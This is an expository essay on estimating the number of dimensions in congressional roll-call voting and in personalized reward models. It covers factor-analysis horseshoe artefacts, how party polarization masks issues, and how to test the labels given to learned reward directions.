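Poole and Rosenthal found that one or two dimensions explain most congressional voting, and that a one-dimensional model correctly predicts over 80% of all votes in the history of Congress. Heckman and Snyder concluded that members' votes depend on attributes specific to each issue as well as on ideology. Leibon and colleagues report that their method usually finds at least five dimensions.

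Fit alone cannot determine how many dimensions to use, because another dimension always allows a fit at least as good. Researchers therefore have to decide how much improvement justifies an extra one. Suppose 100 members cast 50,000 votes on 500 bills, and another dimension raises the geometric mean probability from 0.71 to 0.72. The log-probability of the whole record rises by about 700, but the model gains 600 parameters, one for each member and bill. The Akaike information criterion subtracts 1 per parameter, or 600 in total, so the extra dimension improves the score. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the logarithm of the number of votes per parameter, which is about 5.4 each and 3,200 in total, so the extra dimension makes the score much worse. Aldrich and colleagues call the size of such penalties arbitrary, and most roll-call researchers just look at how much the error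 falls.

The number of dimensions also depends on which votes are analyzed. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that the one-dimensional pattern appears when researchers pool the votes of a whole Congress, but that most major bills and policy areas have several dimensions when examined separately. For example, a disagreement about farm subsidies may explain most of the votes on a farm bill but almost none of the votes in a two-year Congress.

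Leibon and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by analyzing voting records in layers. They group members with similar records, subtract the part of each record that the groups' average votes explain, and look for new groups in what remains. In the Senate of 2003–04, the first layer divided members by party and the second by issue. This suggests that Poole and Rosenthal were right about the dominant pattern and that Heckman and Snyder were right that the votes contain further structure.

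### How strong parties hide other issues

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether scaling could recover the number of dimensions in simulated chambers where that number was known. Each chamber had 101 members with positions on 1 to 20 independent issues, and the two parties were moved apart on up to four of those issues. Members voted on randomly placed proposals, without party pressure or agenda control. The researchers then fitted W-NOMINATE to 525 votes from each of 3,600 chambers.

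When the parties did not differ, a good one-dimensional fit meant that there were few dimensions. But when the parties' averages were three standard deviations apart on a few issues, one dimension fitted about as well as it does in the real Senate, even with 15 issues. The Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since World War II, had a gap of about that size.

If the parties are three standard deviations apart on four issues, their centres are 3 × √4 = 6 apart. The variance of members' positions along the line between the centres is 1 + 3² = 10, compared with 1 in each of the other 14 directions. The party axis therefore dominates the votes, even though it mixes four unrelated issues and leaves out eleven.

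Fitting each party separately largely removes this problem. Aldrich and colleagues did so for the Senate from 1945 to 2010. Voting looked increasingly one-dimensional when both parties were fitted together, but showed no such trend within the parties. They conclude that the parties may have moved apart without the number of issues falling. Their evidence is a visual comparison with simulations and assumes that bills dividing a party come up at random. If leaders keep such bills off the floor, even the votes within a party will only partly show its divisions.

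### Why a single line can bend

Polarization hides dimensions, but factor analysis can also add spurious ones. Suppose three members sit at the left, centre and right of a line and vote without error on 100 bills with evenly spaced cutting points. The centre member disagrees with each of the others on 50 bills, and the outer two disagree on all 100. If we write each voting record as a list of zeros and ones, the straight-line distance between two records is the square root of the number of disagreements. The centre member is therefore 7.1 from each of the others, and the outer two are 10 apart. On a line, they would have to be 14.1 apart. These distances form a right-angled triangle, which needs two dimensions, although the members differ in only one respect.

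With many members, the triangle becomes a curve. If members and cutting points are evenly spaced and we subtract each bill's average, the first two factors look like this:

| Member's true position | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (left end) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 (centre) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 (right end) | 1 | −1 |

The first factor accounts for 61% of the variation, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The second factor is a curved function of the first and adds no information, though a researcher might call it "moderation" and look for its causes. Heckman and Snyder's linear model relies on factor analysis, so some of its extra dimensions could be curves of this kind. The evidence from single bills suggests that others are real.

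Van Schuur and Kiers described the artefact in 1994 for single-peaked survey responses. People at opposite ends both reject moderate items, which makes their answers more alike and pulls the ends of the curve together.

Diaconis and colleagues found two such curves, a horseshoe for each party, in the 2005 House. They measured how often 401 members disagreed on 669 votes, compressed the larger distances because they trusted them less, and mapped the result in three dimensions. They reproduced the pattern with a model in which each party's members are evenly spaced along a line and every Democrat is equally far from every Republican. Three dimensions can therefore come from a party label and a single ordering within each party.

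A curve that is partly an artefact can still reflect real differences in voting. The map ranked Bono 248th and Gutknecht 373rd, far apart among the Republicans, because they voted differently. Researchers have to look at the votes behind a bend to find out whether it reflects a separate disagreement.

### When a reward model would show the bend

LoRe and similar low-rank reward models apply a logistic curve to the rewards, so their results need not bend for the same reason as those of a factor analysis of yes-or-no votes. But single-peaked preferences can still produce a bend. In the example of three users with ideal points at 0, 1 and 2, and terse, medium and long responses at the same positions, two numbers describe each user's preferences: the reward for long minus the reward for terse, and the reward for medium minus the average of the other two. The Gaussian reward is 4 × exp(−d²/2),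 where d is the distance between the user's ideal point and the response.

| | Squared distance: long − terse | Squared distance: medium − average | Gaussian: long − terse | Gaussian: medium − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User at 0 | −4 | 1 | −3.46 | 0.16 |
| User at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.57 |
| User at 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.16 |

With squared distances, every user has the same second weight, so the users lie on a straight line. With a Gaussian reward, they form an arch. A low-rank model needs a second shared function to represent the arch, and a developer could mistake that function for a separate taste for medium answers. The developer can check for this by plotting users' weights against each other. If the points follow a curve, a single ideal point with a flatter utility function may explain both dimensions. Choice data don't determine how the plot is stretched or rotated, but these changes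 can only tilt a curve, not straighten it.

### Prompts and responses as an agenda

In reward learning, developers control the agenda when they choose the prompts and generate the responses. If the two responses in every pair are equally warm, a preference for warmth cannot affect anyone's choices, and the fitted map won't have an axis for it. If longer responses also contain more lists, people who like detail and people who like lists will make the same choices. The resulting axis predicts both groups' choices well, but the data don't establish whether to call it "detail", "length" or "formatting".

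Differences between groups can also put several tastes on one dimension. If annotators come from two groups that differ on length, warmth and politics, the axis between the groups may combine all three, as the party axis did in the simulations. Fitting each group separately would help show whether these tastes are correlated within groups.

### Separating common from individual preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, try to find out what the directions in a personalized reward model mean. They split each user's weights into a part that is the same for everyone and an individual part:

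reward of response x for user i = ⟨e(x), V(w̄ + δ_i)⟩

Here e(x) is the response's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from a frozen reward model. V contains K shared directions, w̄ is the common part of the weights, and δ_i is user i's deviation from it. Unlike LoRe's weights, a user's weights w̄ + δ_i can be negative. The researchers interpret only the common direction Vw̄ and each user's overall direction V(w̄ + δ_i), because the individual columns of V are not identified.

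The split between the common part w̄ and the individual parts δ_i depends on the penalties used in training, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_i leaves all rewards unchanged. In the main analysis of the directions, the penalty on the individual parts is 1,000 times as heavy as the one on the common part. For a given set of user directions, this makes the common direction 99.9% of their average, so "common" here means average. As with the quality term, a majority's taste can count as common even though some users want the opposite.

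They applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. On 200 users from Community Alignment, the original reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and the new method 67.0%. But setting every individual part to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing the penalty on individual parts did not help, nor did looking only at users with at least 250 comparisons. When they fitted individual parts for 60 new users from five comparisons each, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.4%. They found no reliable benefit from the individual parts on PRISM either.

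LoRe scored only 60.8% on the same Community Alignment data. Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in LoRe's published code that left brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses, so a model could identify the rejected responses without learning any preference. After corresponding with LoRe's developers, Eldagla and colleagues attribute the higher accuracies in the original paper to this error. The 71.0% that LoRe reached on PRISM may therefore be too high.

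One test of whether the method could find individual tastes at all used artificial ones. Giving two groups of PRISM users opposite preferences along one direction of the embedding raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect differences in taste, but the artificial signal was very strong, at half the size of the typical difference between two responses. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its usual size along any one of them would be 1/64 of the total, which would make the artificial signal about 32 times as large as the usual difference along one dimension.

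The result is good evidence that these embeddings contain no strong individual tastes that a linear model can easily find, but it is weak evidence that people agree, because the reward model that supplied the embeddings may already have discarded what distinguishes people's tastes, as in Barreto and colleagues' experiments. Planting a signal directly in the embeddings doesn't test for this.

### How the researchers labelled the common direction

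For each of 11 concepts, such as confidence, helpfulness and formatting, Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in that concept. They averaged the differences between the paired responses' embeddings to get a direction for each concept. They then measured the cosine similarity between each concept's direction and the common direction in Community Alignment, and compared the results with those for 10,000 random directions.

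Seven concepts passed. Confidence had the highest cosine, at 0.077, while the strongest results from chance would usually be about 0.03. The association is real, but "confidence" is a poor label for the direction because it accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared norm.

They checked the labels in several ways:

- After they removed the component that the common direction shares with the original reward model, five of the seven concepts still passed.
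- Choosing the response with more words predicted only 50.8% of preferences, so the direction is not simply length.
- When they randomly reversed the recorded choices and refitted the model, accuracy fell to chance and no concept passed.
- When a second language model wrote the examples for six of the concepts from identical prompts, the average cosine between the two versions of a concept was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two versions had little in common and even differed in sign.

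The last check is the most damaging. Splitting one model's examples in half gave cosines of about 0.95, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the disagreement. A label such as "repetition" partly describes how a particular language model writes repetitive text.

Cosines may also be the wrong measure. Real responses vary much more in some directions than in others, so two directions with a low cosine can still rank most responses alike. The common direction is almost perpendicular to the original reward model's, with a cosine of 0.05, yet their scores for actual responses correlate at 0.75. The researchers also fitted the common direction separately on two halves of the users. The two results had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92.

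### Tests for a label

An axis's label should let people predict the scores of responses that weren't used to choose the label. To test "formality", a developer could ask people to rate the formality of new responses without seeing their scores on the axis, then compare the ratings with the scores. The developer should also test rival labels. If the scores have a correlation of 0.6 with formality and 0.9 with length, "length" is the better name.

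A dimension's label should also hold for different prompts, but it is unclear whether any label for Eldagla and colleagues' common direction would. The direction fitted on PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for a direction fitted on Community Alignment itself. Any name that fits the PRISM direction may therefore describe PRISM's prompts and responses as much as people's general preferences.

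Neither test can separate features that always occur together, such as length and lists. To separate them, a developer has to edit responses so that only one feature changes, as Blair and colleagues did when they reversed an opinion but kept its wording. Suppose adding 100 words of plain prose raises the score on a "length" axis by 0.1, while turning the existing text into a list raises it by 0.9. Then the axis mainly measures formatting, even if length predicted its scores well on every unedited response. Since two language models can disagree about what repetition looks like, more than one writer should make the edits, and people should check that nothing else has changed.
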